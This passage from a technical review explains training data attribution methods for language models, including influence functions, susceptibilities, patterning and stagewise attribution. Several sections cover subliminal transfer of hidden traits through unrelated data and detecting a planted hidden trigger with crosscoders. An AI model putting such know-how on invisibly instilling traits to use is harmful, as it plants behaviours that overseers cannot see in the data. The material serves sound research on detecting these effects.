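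Let X be the activity of these features on a set of prompts, and Y the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't". A ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, then gives each feature a weight:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

A feature with a positive weight predicts refusal. The method scores a training example by taking one gradient step on it and estimating how the features' weights change. The step can change these weights by altering the features' activity or the probability of refusal, and the method reports the two effects separately. For one feature that responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, harmful and harmless training examples changed the activity about equally. The harmful examples, which came with refusals, had a larger effect on the feature's weight because they raised the probability of refusal more.

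One training example can affect many features. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as expected, but it also made a feature for copyright questions less predictive of refusal.

The weakness is the simple model, a regression that predicted Llama's refusals with only 64–70% accuracy. On the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68% of the time. Some of the weights are also misleading. In five of the six regressions, the feature with the largest positive weight was associated with fewer refusals in the raw data. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the regression using the feature to correct for others. Tracing such a weight to training examples might therefore explain only the regression, not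 Llama.

They also retrained the model after removing examples whose main effect was on unintended features. On 200 test prompts, the model trained on all 200 examples scored 79.5%. Removing flagged examples after human review gave 84.0%, a difference of nine prompts, and removing them without review gave 80.0%. The original model scored 85.0% before fine-tuning, but it refused fewer harmful requests. They did not test removing the same number of random examples, so the improvement may have come from having less data or a different balance of harmful and harmless examples.

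### Traits that leave no visible trace

A reader could recognise most of the harmful examples in these tests. Subliminal learning is a harder case because a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up the teacher's traits, such as a preference for owls, even when the outputs have nothing to do with owls. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a trait can survive even when another model paraphrases every training example.

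In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used datasets from that study to test attribution methods. They point out that having a language model judge each document can work well when a behaviour is obvious in the text, but is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. The datasets are useful because the researchers know which documents came from a teacher with the trait and have a clean version of each for comparison.

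The figures that follow come from a second-hand account, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical commentary written by an AI model. The teacher and student were both copies of Gemma 3 12B, and the teacher favoured one of four subjects: Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. There were 4,000 documents from the teacher, none of which openly mentioned the subject. The researchers replaced 1% of them with their clean versions, trained a new student, and measured how often it mentioned the subject:

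| How the replaced documents were chosen | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| By a language-model judge | 54% |
| By *MAGIC* | 37% |
| By SwapMagic, a new method from the study | 31% |

*MAGIC*, which differentiates through the whole training run, found causes that a judge reading the text mostly missed. Some documents evidently matter far more than others, though their wording doesn't make this obvious. If the trait were spread evenly across thousands of documents, the effect of replacing so few would be surprising.

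This result supports influence methods, but not specifically those with internal targets, because the standard form of *MAGIC* measures the effect of data on the model's output. An internal target helps when a query contains distracting words, but the difficulty here is recognising which training documents matter. A gradient can help with that for any target, because it depends on how the document would change the model and not only on what the document appears to be about.

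The study also tested methods for identifying the trait without knowing the subject. According to Barlark, a method called GradDiff labelled the four datasets British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, while the labels from a rival method, ActDiff, were less obviously connected to the subjects. If the methods compare gradients and activations, as their names suggest, this fits Kowal and colleagues' finding that gradients are more reliable when the data do not resemble the trait. Rosser and colleagues reportedly say that the methods need a lot of compute and that their test was unrealistically favourable, so success on ordinary training data may be much harder.

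A direction could still be the right target for some hidden traits. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a single vector added to the activations mediates subliminal learning in two open models. The instruction that gives the teacher its trait has almost the same effect as adding this vector. Concept Influence would then have a well-defined target, if researchers could find the vector. The vector filter might still fail, because a document can teach the trait without strongly activating the direction when the original model reads it. Kowal and colleagues tested neither method on such data.

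Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, studied an even more extreme case, with no teacher. They trained models to continue lists of random numbers and estimated, for each number, how much training on it would push the model towards naming a chosen animal as its favourite. They then trained a new model on the same lists, using these scores to choose which numbers to leave out of the loss. This changed which animal the model named.

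The scores were first-order estimates of the effect on an answer, not on any internal component. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed and data order, so no description of the numbers alone could explain the effect. Long and Paulo call the research preliminary and don't know why it works, but it suggests that some training data attributions are true of only one training run.

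### Choosing the wrong target

If a researcher chooses the wrong direction, an attribution method still produces a ranking, and the ranking can look sensible. Suppose a trait depends only on the first of two activation values, so the correct direction is (1, 0), but the researcher uses (0.6, 0.8). Training example A would move the activations by (1, 0), and example B would move them by (0, 1). A scores 0.6 on the researcher's direction and B scores 0.8, so B ranks first even though only A affects the trait.

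Retraining can expose such a mistake if the researcher measures the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues did this by judging the retrained models' answers. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on the head's prefix matching score, which shows that the data affect the head but not that the head matters for copying. So they also disabled the target head in the smallest model at different stages of training and measured how much the score of the correct token fell. The size of this drop closely followed the prefix matching score, so the head was a reasonable target in that model.

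Heads in larger models may be less reliable targets. When Chen and colleagues changed the data for the 160-million-parameter model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. Someone tracking only the first head would have concluded that the data had damaged copying, when other heads might simply have taken it over. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads generally changed in the same direction and kept their roles.

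Even when the component is correctly identified, a score restricted to its parameters can also miss training data that matters. An induction head can't find a match without the previous-token head, but a score restricted to the induction head's parameters leaves out a passage's effect on the earlier head. As a rough illustration, suppose the strength of copying is p × q, where p is the strength of the previous-token head and q that of the induction head. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.8, a passage that raises p by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the product, while one that raises q by 0.1 adds only 0.01. The restricted score would be zero for the first passage and 0.01 for the second, even though the first increased the strength of copying eight times as much.

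Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out these indirect effects. They considered adding up influence along the whole path, but a score for the previous-token head could then include effects that came through the induction head, and the two would be hard to separate.

Researchers can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong component or direction by intervening on it before tracing it to training data. If strengthening a supposed sycophancy direction doesn't make the model more sycophantic, there is little reason to look for the data behind it. This test can rule out a direction that merely accompanies the trait, but it can't show that the trait has no other causes inside the model. Training data that act through those other causes would get low influence scores.

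It may also be possible to find the target automatically. Kowal and colleagues trained a model with 33 million parameters to respond abnormally to a hidden trigger. They used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained here on activations from several layers, to look for features that were new after this training. The method used no information about the trigger or the abnormal response. Ranking training examples by their Concept Influence on the new features separated those with the trigger from harmless ones with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. The model was tiny and half of its training examples contained the trigger, so the new features were probably much easier to find than those behind a rare or subtle trait.

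## How internal components respond to changes in the data

Mechanistic data attribution still requires an inverse Hessian, and researchers have to know what a head does before they can choose a score to trace. The Bayesian influence function replaces the inverse Hessian with statistics from many slightly altered copies of the trained model. Susceptibilities use the same calculation with a target defined for any component, so researchers don't need to know what the component does first.

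### The local posterior

Both methods start from the local posterior, a probability distribution over parameters near the trained model that favours those with low training loss:

probability of θ ∝ exp(−[ℓ₁(θ) + ... + ℓₙ(θ)] − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²)

A parameter setting whose total training loss is higher by 1 is about 37% as probable. The last term is the same penalty that damping adds to the training loss, and it keeps the distribution close to the trained parameters θ*. Without it, a neural network's posterior could spread over many distant solutions unrelated to the model under study.

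The trained network is a single setting of the parameters, so the distribution over parameters is a mathematical device. It is wide in directions where the loss is nearly flat and narrow in directions where the loss is steep. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls it the network's local Bayesian model and uses it to study the network's behaviour.

### Influence as a covariance

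The Bayesian influence function measures how the average of a target quantity f over the posterior changes as one training example gains weight. Raising the weight of example m from 1 to 1 + ε multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(−ε ℓₘ(θ)), which is about 1 − ε ℓₘ(θ) when ε is small. Settings with a high loss on m become less probable and the others more probable. After rescaling so that the probabilities still add up to one, the factor is

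1 − ε (ℓₘ(θ) − average of ℓₘ)

Averaging f with these new probabilities changes it by −ε times the covariance of f and ℓₘ. Therefore

Bayesian influence of m on f = −Cov(f, ℓₘ)

If the settings that do well on the training example also tend to do well on the query, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, so the example helps. The formula contains no gradient or Hessian, and it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

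The three data points 1, 2 and 6 show how this compares with the classical influence function. Their total loss is 3 × ½(w − 3)² plus a constant, so without the penalty the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/3. Writing w = 3 + x, the two losses are

loss on the query at 4 = ½x² − x + ½

loss on the point 6 = ½x² − 3x + 4½

The linear terms have a covariance of 3 × 1/3 = 1. The squared terms have a covariance of a quarter of the variance of x², which is ¼ × 2/9 = 1/18. The mixed terms are zero because the distribution is symmetric. The Bayesian influence of the point 6 is therefore −1 − 1/18, or about −1.056, compared with a classical influence of −1.

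The extra 1/18 comes from the width of the posterior. More weight on the point 6 moves the posterior's mean towards 6, which accounts for the −1. It also adds curvature to the training loss, which narrows the posterior. This narrowing lowers the average loss on the query, whichever way the mean moves. If the query were at 3, where the model predicts, its gradient and every classical influence would be zero, but the Bayesian influence of the point 6 would still be −1/18.

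Kreer and colleagues derive the general form of this result. When the posterior is close to a normal distribution, the first term of the Bayesian influence is the damped classical influence, with γ as the damping constant. The remaining terms depend on second and higher derivatives and shrink faster than the first as the dataset grows. With 100 copies of each point, the classical influence of one copy of 6 is −0.01 and the correction is about −0.000006. The Bayesian and classical influences should differ more in neural networks, where the posterior isn't close to normal because many directions have no curvature.

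### Sampling nearby models

Nobody can calculate the covariance exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it from samples. The usual method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is gradient descent with added noise:

new θ = θ − ½η × [nβ × average gradient on a batch + γ(θ − θ*)] + random noise with variance η

The gradient pulls the parameters towards low loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the trained model, and the noise keeps them moving. The inverse temperature β sets the weight of the training loss relative to the other two terms. At each sampled setting of the parameters, the researchers run the model on the training examples and the queries and record the losses. The estimated influence of a training example on a query is the negative of the sample covariance between their losses.

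Suppose three samples in the data-point example land at 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6:

| Sampled w | Loss on the query at 4 | Loss on the point 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.28 | 6.48 |
| 3.0 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 3.6 | 0.08 | 2.88 |

The two losses fall together, with a sample covariance of 1.09, so the estimated influence is −1.09. Real estimates use hundreds or thousands of samples.

Because a language model's loss is recorded for each token separately, the same samples give the influence of every training token on every query token. A standard EK-FAC calculation measures a training token's effect only on the query as a whole. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and between "3" and "three". The sampling can also include attention parameters, which EK-FAC studies have often treated as fixed.

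### Accuracy and cost compared with EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues tested the scores by retraining an image classifier of about two million parameters with random parts of the CIFAR-10 photograph collection removed. They compared predicted with actual losses using the linear datamodelling score. The Bayesian influence function performed about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, and both outperformed TRAK and the plain dot product of gradients. They ran TRAK on a single model, although it works better when averaged over several. Results for all the methods varied together, and substantially, between repetitions with different random seeds. The researchers consider two explanations, that the test may be unreliable or that influence functions in general may not capture the true effect of removing examples.

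The Bayesian influence function did worse on a language model. For Pythia-14M fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, its best score from a wide search over sampling settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain dot product. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap. They may be right, but so far the method has no demonstrated advantage in predicting the effects of retraining a language model.

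The Bayesian version's main advantage is speed on large models when there are few queries. EK-FAC first has to fit its approximate Hessian, which took up 41 gigabytes for Pythia-2.8B. For the largest models and a small task (400 training passages and 18 queries), the Bayesian version was about 100 times faster. On the small image classifier, where fitting is quick, EK-FAC was about five times faster. EK-FAC's fitting time also matters less as the number of queries grows. Accuracy was not tested at the larger scale, where the hundredfold speed-up was measured, because retraining would have taken too much computation.

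The two methods occasionally disagree about whether an example helps or hurts. For a photograph of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian influence function but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different scales. Pictures of oranges could teach a model to recognise fruit in general but also make it harder for the model to tell a lemon from an orange. The width of the posterior would then affect which relationship a researcher sees.

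### From influence to susceptibility

A susceptibility measures the response of a posterior average to a small change in the data distribution. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is the response of a material's magnetisation to an external field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, adapted the idea to language models. They start from the original data, replace a small fraction h with data of another kind, such as computer code, and ask how fast the average of f changes. If L is the average loss on the original data and L′ the average loss on the new data, then

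susceptibility of f = (1/nβ) × rate of change of the average of f with h = −Cov(f, L′ − L)

The new data can also be a single token in its context. L′ is then the loss on that token, and a dataset's susceptibility is the average of its tokens' susceptibilities.

If f is the loss on a query and L′ is the loss on one example, this is nearly the Bayesian influence of that example, so Baker and colleagues describe influence functions as a special case of susceptibilities. The only difference is the −L, which appears because replacing data takes weight away from all the existing examples, whereas influence only adds weight to one.

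The three data points have Bayesian influences of about 0.611, 0.278 and −1.056 on the query at 4. These add up to −1/6 rather than zero because extra weight on any of the points narrows the posterior. Subtracting their average of −1/18 from each gives the classical values of 2/3, 1/3 and −1. The subtraction removes the whole difference from the classical values because all three points have the same curvature, so shifting weight between them moves the posterior without changing its width.

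### A target for one attention head

Baker and colleagues choose a target that requires no knowledge of what a head does. For a component C, such as an attention head, they use

f(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ*), with only the parameters of C allowed to vary

The average of f over the posterior is the typical rise in loss when the head's parameters vary while the rest of the network stays fixed. This average is closely related to the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a solution is.

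The local learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of parameter settings near θ* with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. In the limit of small ε, halving ε divides this volume by 2^λ. For the loss ½(w − 3)², these settings form an interval whose length is proportional to √ε. Halving ε divides the length by √2, so λ is ½. Each fully constrained parameter contributes ½ to λ.

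In the model that predicts u + v, the low-loss settings form a strip around the line u + v = 3. As the loss threshold falls, only the strip's width shrinks, so λ is still ½ despite the two parameters. If the loss rose as the fourth power of a parameter's distance from its best value, that parameter would contribute ¼. Barez and colleagues point out that two neural networks with similar loss can differ substantially in effective complexity, which λ measures.

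Researchers estimate the coefficient with the same samples they use for influence:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss over the samples − loss at θ*)

With the three data points, nβ is 3 and the average loss exceeds its minimum by ½ × 1/3 = 1/6. Multiplying the two gives the correct value, ½. For a single head, the average in this formula is the average of Baker and colleagues' target, so the head's susceptibility is roughly the rate at which its complexity changes as the data change.

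### What the sign means

A small change to an attention head that raises the overall loss may raise the loss a lot on one token and hardly at all on another. Baker and colleagues call a negative susceptibility *expression*, meaning the head helps predict the token in that context. They call a positive susceptibility *suppression*, meaning the head makes the token less probable, perhaps because the head predicts something else.

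The second label can be too strong. The formula subtracts the average loss, so it compares each token with the average token. Suppose that random changes to a head usually raise the overall loss by 0.1, and that the same changes affect three tokens as follows:

| Change in the token's loss | Susceptibility | What the head does |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.4 | Negative | Helps predict the token more than average |
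| Rises by 0.05 | Positive | Helps predict the token less than average |
| Falls by 0.2 | Positive | Works against the token |

The head suppresses only the third token, yet the second also has a positive score. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average score before their main analysis, but the resulting scores are still relative to an average token.

Susceptibility scores distinguish between uses of the same token. In scientific papers, the token "to" had a positive susceptibility for one head when it was an ordinary English word and a negative one when it was part of a LaTeX command for an arrow. For the heads and datasets that Baker and colleagues compared, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with how much ablating (disabling) the head raised the loss on that token. Susceptibilities therefore provide a new kind of evidence, different from ablation, but ablation can't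 directly confirm what an individual score appears to show.

### Structural inference

Researchers can use the susceptibility of each head to each token to look for groups of heads that respond similarly to the data. Baker and colleagues call this structural inference. They used a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no feed-forward blocks. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, patents and company emails, and arranged the susceptibilities in a response matrix with one row per token and one column per head.

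They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in such a table. These patterns are called principal components, but they are not components of the network. Each pattern has a number for every token and every head.

| Principal component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
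| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word boundaries, with all heads responding alike |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

In the second principal component, the two induction heads and the three first-layer heads that work with them had positive values, while the other 11 heads had negative values. Tokens that completed an induction pattern were at one end of the component, and word endings were at the other. The same separation of heads appeared in all four models trained from different random seeds.

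This result is impressive because the calculation used no information about what any head does, but the researchers needed that information to interpret it. Earlier ablation experiments had identified the induction circuit in this model, and someone without them might not have looked closely at a pattern that accounts for less than 2% of the variance. Wang and Murfet add that the separation is less clean if the scores for each head are not first put on a common scale. They also describe the second principal component as the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, not the circuit alone.

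Baker and colleagues don't expect principal component analysis to be enough for larger models, whose patterns are more complex. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) instead groups tokens with similar susceptibilities into clusters. It found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M and compared them with sparse autoencoder features from a larger model, Pythia-70M. For 259 clusters (50.8%), at least one feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and much less active on those of other clusters.

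Sparse autoencoders are trained on activations, while susceptibilities come from changes to the parameters, so the overlap suggests that two quite different methods detect some of the same structure. But *Towards Spectroscopy* cautions against overinterpreting the match rate. Several features are normally active on any token, so each cluster has many chances to match one. Both methods could also be detecting the same obvious regularities of text, such as punctuation and code, without revealing how either model processes them.

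### Patterning

The response matrix predicts how changes in the data will affect the model's components. Wang and Murfet use it in reverse, to choose the data that should produce a desired change. They call this patterning and write it as

change in targets = response matrix × change in data weights

change in data weights = inverse of response matrix × desired change in targets

Suppose there are two heads and two groups of training examples. One unit of extra weight on group A lowers the first head's target by 2 and the second's by 1. One unit on group B lowers the first head's target by 1 and raises the second's by 1. Adding a third of a unit to each group would lower the first target by 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and leave the second unchanged, because the effects on the second cancel out. In practice, examples far outnumber targets, so many choices of weights would produce the desired result. The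 method uses a pseudo-inverse to find the choice with the smallest overall change.

In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit in the same 3-million-parameter architecture. Because they targeted the second principal component, the calculation simplified to reweighting tokens by their position on it. They multiplied the loss on tokens with strong induction patterns by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models with each weighting.

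Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of 0. With a weight of 2 or 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix matching scores. Normally trained models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

The heads still formed in the deletion experiments of mechanistic data attribution, but those experiments removed only some of the passages from one period of training. Here the reweighting applied to strong induction patterns throughout training, much as Şahin and colleagues excluded every repeated pair from the loss. The reweighting also changed the models' responses to numbers, word parts and opening brackets, so it wasn't perfectly specific.

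A simple search for repeated pairs would probably have selected many of the same tokens. The experiment therefore shows that susceptibilities can find the relevant data, but it is a weak test of whether they are needed to find it.

### Choosing which bracket rule a model learns

The bracket task is a harder test because the two rules, Equal-Count and Nested, give the same answer on every training string. When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's.

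They measured susceptibilities in 30 models that ranged from one rule to the other, and found two kinds of string with large differences:

- **Almost nested:** strings that would be valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end. More of these should raise the coefficient of the Nested solution and so favour Equal-Count.
- **Almost equal:** strings with two brackets too many of one type, in which closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of the string. More of these should raise the coefficient of the Equal-Count solution and so favour Nested.

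Both rules reject both kinds of string, so none of the added examples directly reveals the right rule. Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each kind and trained 100 models on each dataset, then tested them on the excluded strings such as "))((", where only a model that follows Nested answers correctly:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
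| With more almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as predicted. All 100 models learned Equal-Count. Measurements on 15 of the original models confirmed that the new data raised the coefficient of Nested solutions but hardly affected the others.

The second change to the data shifted the models in the intended direction, but not for the reason Wang and Murfet had predicted. The calculation they used to select the added strings predicted that the coefficient of Equal-Count solutions would rise. Instead, the coefficient fell for both kinds of solution. It fell further for Nested solutions, which still made them simpler relative to Equal-Count ones. Wang and Murfet suspect that the added data were too large a change for a linear prediction. The theory therefore explains this result only after the new coefficients are known.

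Even so, the two shifts are strong evidence that training data can determine which internal solution a model learns without changing what counts as a correct answer. But the method depended on knowing both rules in advance and having models that followed each one, and a developer worried about an unknown rule in a large language model would have neither.

### A reward model with nine billion parameters

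Patterning has also worked on a much larger model, though with test losses as targets. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model, which scores an AI assistant's possible responses so that training can favour the better ones. Such models tend to prefer long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers reweighted 74,508 training pairs, aiming to lower the loss on a benchmark's hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and to raise it on easy ones, where the better answer has the more elaborate style.

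Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 14.2 percentage points, averaged over five training runs, and accuracy on the easy ones fell by 14.0. Overall accuracy on the benchmark hardly changed. One would expect this pattern from a model that relies less on style. Reweighting the pairs by length alone did much worse. The weights also worked, without being recalculated, for models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family. However, the researchers chose the intervention's strength using results on the same benchmark, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on other tests.

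As a serious side effect, accuracy dropped by 44.1 points on easy comparisons where the model should favour answering a harmless but sensitive question. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. This diagnosis was possible because each weight belongs to a particular training pair. None of the study's targets measures a particular head or circuit, so it supports using the method to shape behaviour more than to shape internal structure.

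### Whether the geometry matches a known circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun tested the link between a component's geometry and its causal role in a larger model. They studied how tightly the data constrain each component, using the local learning coefficient and the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how quickly the model's predictions change as its parameters move. They did not measure susceptibilities.

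The researchers first used interventions alone to identify 26 components of Pythia-1B that complete nested brackets. They then measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 checkpoints. In the finished model, the components with the highest learning coefficients tended to matter most when ablated, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit.

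Across checkpoints, changes in a component's total Fisher information had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher information with the typical ablation effect of all components instead of its own. A measure of how strongly the predictions respond to scaling a component's output was much more specific to that component, but this measure is itself close to a small ablation.

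So far, geometry has been of limited use for finding which components of a large model perform a given task. It might still identify which ones to study more closely, at least on simple synthetic inputs.

### How far the samples should wander

Ji and colleagues' results also raise a problem for the sampling that all these methods use. Under standard settings, the noisy gradient method moved each weight of Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples described models that behave differently from the one under study. A penalty strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined where the samples went, so they contained little information about the data.

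In the region where predictions stayed the same, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. When Ji and colleagues moved the weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the average loss differed from its quadratic approximation by only 0.04%. This weakens one of the main arguments for replacing the Hessian with samples, that samples capture more than curvature. Outside that region the samples did capture more, but mainly a trend common to all components rather than the role of any particular one. Ji and colleagues studied learning coefficients in one model on one task, and influence scores may behave differently.

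The settings β and γ make the problem harder because they help define the local posterior. Changing them changes the quantity researchers are estimating, as well as the accuracy of the estimate. Kreer and colleagues used values of nβ from 10 to 2,000 and of γ from 300 to 50,000 in different experiments. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. At those values, the penalty outweighs the training data in every direction where the average loss has a curvature below 10. Nobody has found a principled way to choose these numbers, although image-classifier results were fairly stable across many choices.

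Computation is also a constraint, because the head-level targets require separate sampling for each component. Baker and colleagues estimate that analysing every head at a single checkpoint costs about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

### Whether training behaves like Bayesian inference

The covariance formula is exact for the posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent rather than sampling them from a posterior. A Bayesian influence describes how a distribution around the finished model would shift. Using it to predict retraining assumes that a new training run would shift in a similar way. Patterning makes the stronger assumption that training tends to find the solutions the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support.

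Their own experiments add to that support, because they used susceptibilities measured in finished models to change what new models learned from scratch. That goes beyond what the proximal Bregman response justifies expecting from ordinary influence scores. But the clearest successes involve tiny models and structures that the researchers already understood. Gradient descent could also respond to the added bracket strings for reasons unrelated to the posterior, for example because a model learns one rule earlier in training and then gets no training signal to change it. Comparing the two explanations would require tracking the learning coefficients and the models' answers throughout training, not only at the end.

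## How influence changes during training

Researchers usually calculate influence at a single checkpoint, most often the last. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that this can mislead, because the same training example can improve a model's performance on a query early in training and worsen it later. Suppose a network is learning facts about living things. While it is learning to tell animals from plants, an example about a dog helps it answer questions about a sparrow. When it moves on to telling mammals from birds, the same example makes it more likely to say that sparrows have fur and four legs.

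Stagewise data attribution follows influence through the whole training run. It aims to trace a behaviour to the data behind it and to the period when those data had their effect. It uses the Bayesian influence function, which doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. If the model hasn't yet trained on an example at an early checkpoint, the example's weight is 0 instead of 1, and its influence is the effect of introducing it.

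### Why the sign can change

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the dog's influence can reverse. Suppose the network can't yet tell the dog from the sparrow, so it gives both the same output for two features. "Can move" is true of both animals, and "has fur" is true only of the dog. The loss on each feature is ½(output − target)². Any change in the parameters moves the outputs for both animals together, so the dot product of the two gradients is a reasonable approximation of influence:

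| Period | Output for "can move" | Output for "has fur" | Influence of the dog on the sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.1 | −[(−0.8)(−0.8) + (0.1)(−0.9)] = −0.55 |
| Later | 1.0 | 0.5 | −[(0)(0) + (0.5)(−0.5)] = +0.25 |

Early in training, the dog example improves the network's predictions for the other animal because the network has not yet learned what the two have in common. Once it has, only the difference between them is left to learn, and the dog example makes those predictions worse. When the network can answer correctly for both animals, the gradients are zero and the dog example no longer has any influence.

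### Influence within and between stages

Lee and colleagues derive the same prediction from the posterior. They treat a stage as a region of parameter settings with one kind of solution, and a transition as a shift of posterior weight from one region to another. Let a and b be the losses on two samples. Their averages are a₁ and b₁ in the old stage and a₂ and b₂ in the new stage, which has posterior weight p.

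Within a stage, the average of the product ab is the covariance there, C, plus the product of the two average losses. Across both stages, the average of ab is therefore

(1 − p)(C₁ + a₁b₁) + p(C₂ + a₂b₂)

To get the covariance, subtract the product of the overall averages, which are (1 − p)a₁ + pa₂ and (1 − p)b₁ + pb₂. This leaves

Cov(a, b) = (1 − p)C₁ + pC₂ + p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

Influence is the negative of this covariance. The terms with C₁ and C₂ add up to the average covariance within the stages. The last term is the covariance between stages, which exists because moving from one solution to the other changes both losses.

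Suppose the average losses on the two samples are 2.0 and 1.5 in the old stage and 1.0 and 2.5 in the new one. The new solution is better on one sample and worse on the other. Halfway through the transition, the between-stage covariance is

0.5 × 0.5 × (2.0 − 1.0) × (1.5 − 2.5) = −0.25

If the covariance within each stage is 0.10, the total is −0.15. The influence was −0.10 before the transition, so it has gone from helpful to harmful:

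| Weight of the new stage | Covariance within stages | Covariance between stages | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

The sign change here is temporary. The influence would stay positive only if the covariance within the new stage were negative. If the new solution were better by 1.0 on both samples, the between-stage covariance would be +0.25 and the influence would dip to −0.35, the point at which the training sample would be most helpful.

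Such a peak can be brief. In the earlier comparison of a simple solution with a more complex one, the preferred solution changed after about 4,200 training examples. With the covariances in the table, the influence would be positive only within a window of about 470 examples around that point. The peak is largest for the samples on which the two solutions differ most, so Lee and colleagues suggest using peaks to find the samples that characterise a transition.

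The formula assumes a posterior that covers both solutions, but in practice the sampling starts from one checkpoint and a penalty keeps it nearby. If the sampling can't reach the other solution, the estimate will omit the between-stage part.

### A network that learns animals and plants first

Lee and colleagues tested the predictions on a two-layer linear network that learned 15 features of eight living things. Every training step used all eight, so the order of the data played no part. Networks of this kind learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and with small starting weights the timing has a simple formula:

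time to learn half of a distinction ≈ (τ/2s) × log(s/g₀)

Here s is the strength of the distinction in the data, g₀ is its strength in the untrained network, and τ sets the timescale. A distinction that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. The network first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

The dog's influence on the sparrow changed as predicted. Training on the dog improved the network's predictions for the sparrow while the network was learning about animals, and worsened them while it was learning about birds. The peaks in influence came when the network's internal representations of the two groups began to separate.

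Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining the network without the dog and comparing the losses on the other objects throughout training. The curves resembled both the Bayesian influence and a formula they derived for this network. The match with the Bayesian influence is partly due to selection, because they showed the sampling settings that agreed best with retraining. The formula had no sampling settings to choose, so its match with retraining is better evidence.

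They also found the pattern with the damped classical influence function, which can't include a between-stage part because it uses only the gradients and curvature at one setting of the parameters. The toy network is therefore good evidence that influence changes sign and peaks, but it doesn't show that a posterior split between two solutions causes this.

### Removing an example for a short time

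If timing matters, removing the dog briefly should have different effects at different points in training. Lee and colleagues removed it for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a time, varying the starting point in steps of 200 epochs, and added up the change in the other objects' losses during each removal. Removing the dog raised the cat's loss most around epoch 3,000 and lowered it most around epoch 6,000. The dog's influence on the cat was most helpful and most harmful at about those times, respectively. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, because the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

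This confirms that the scores identify when the dog affects learning. It doesn't show that the effect lasts, because the measurement stopped when the dog returned, and the network may have caught up afterwards.

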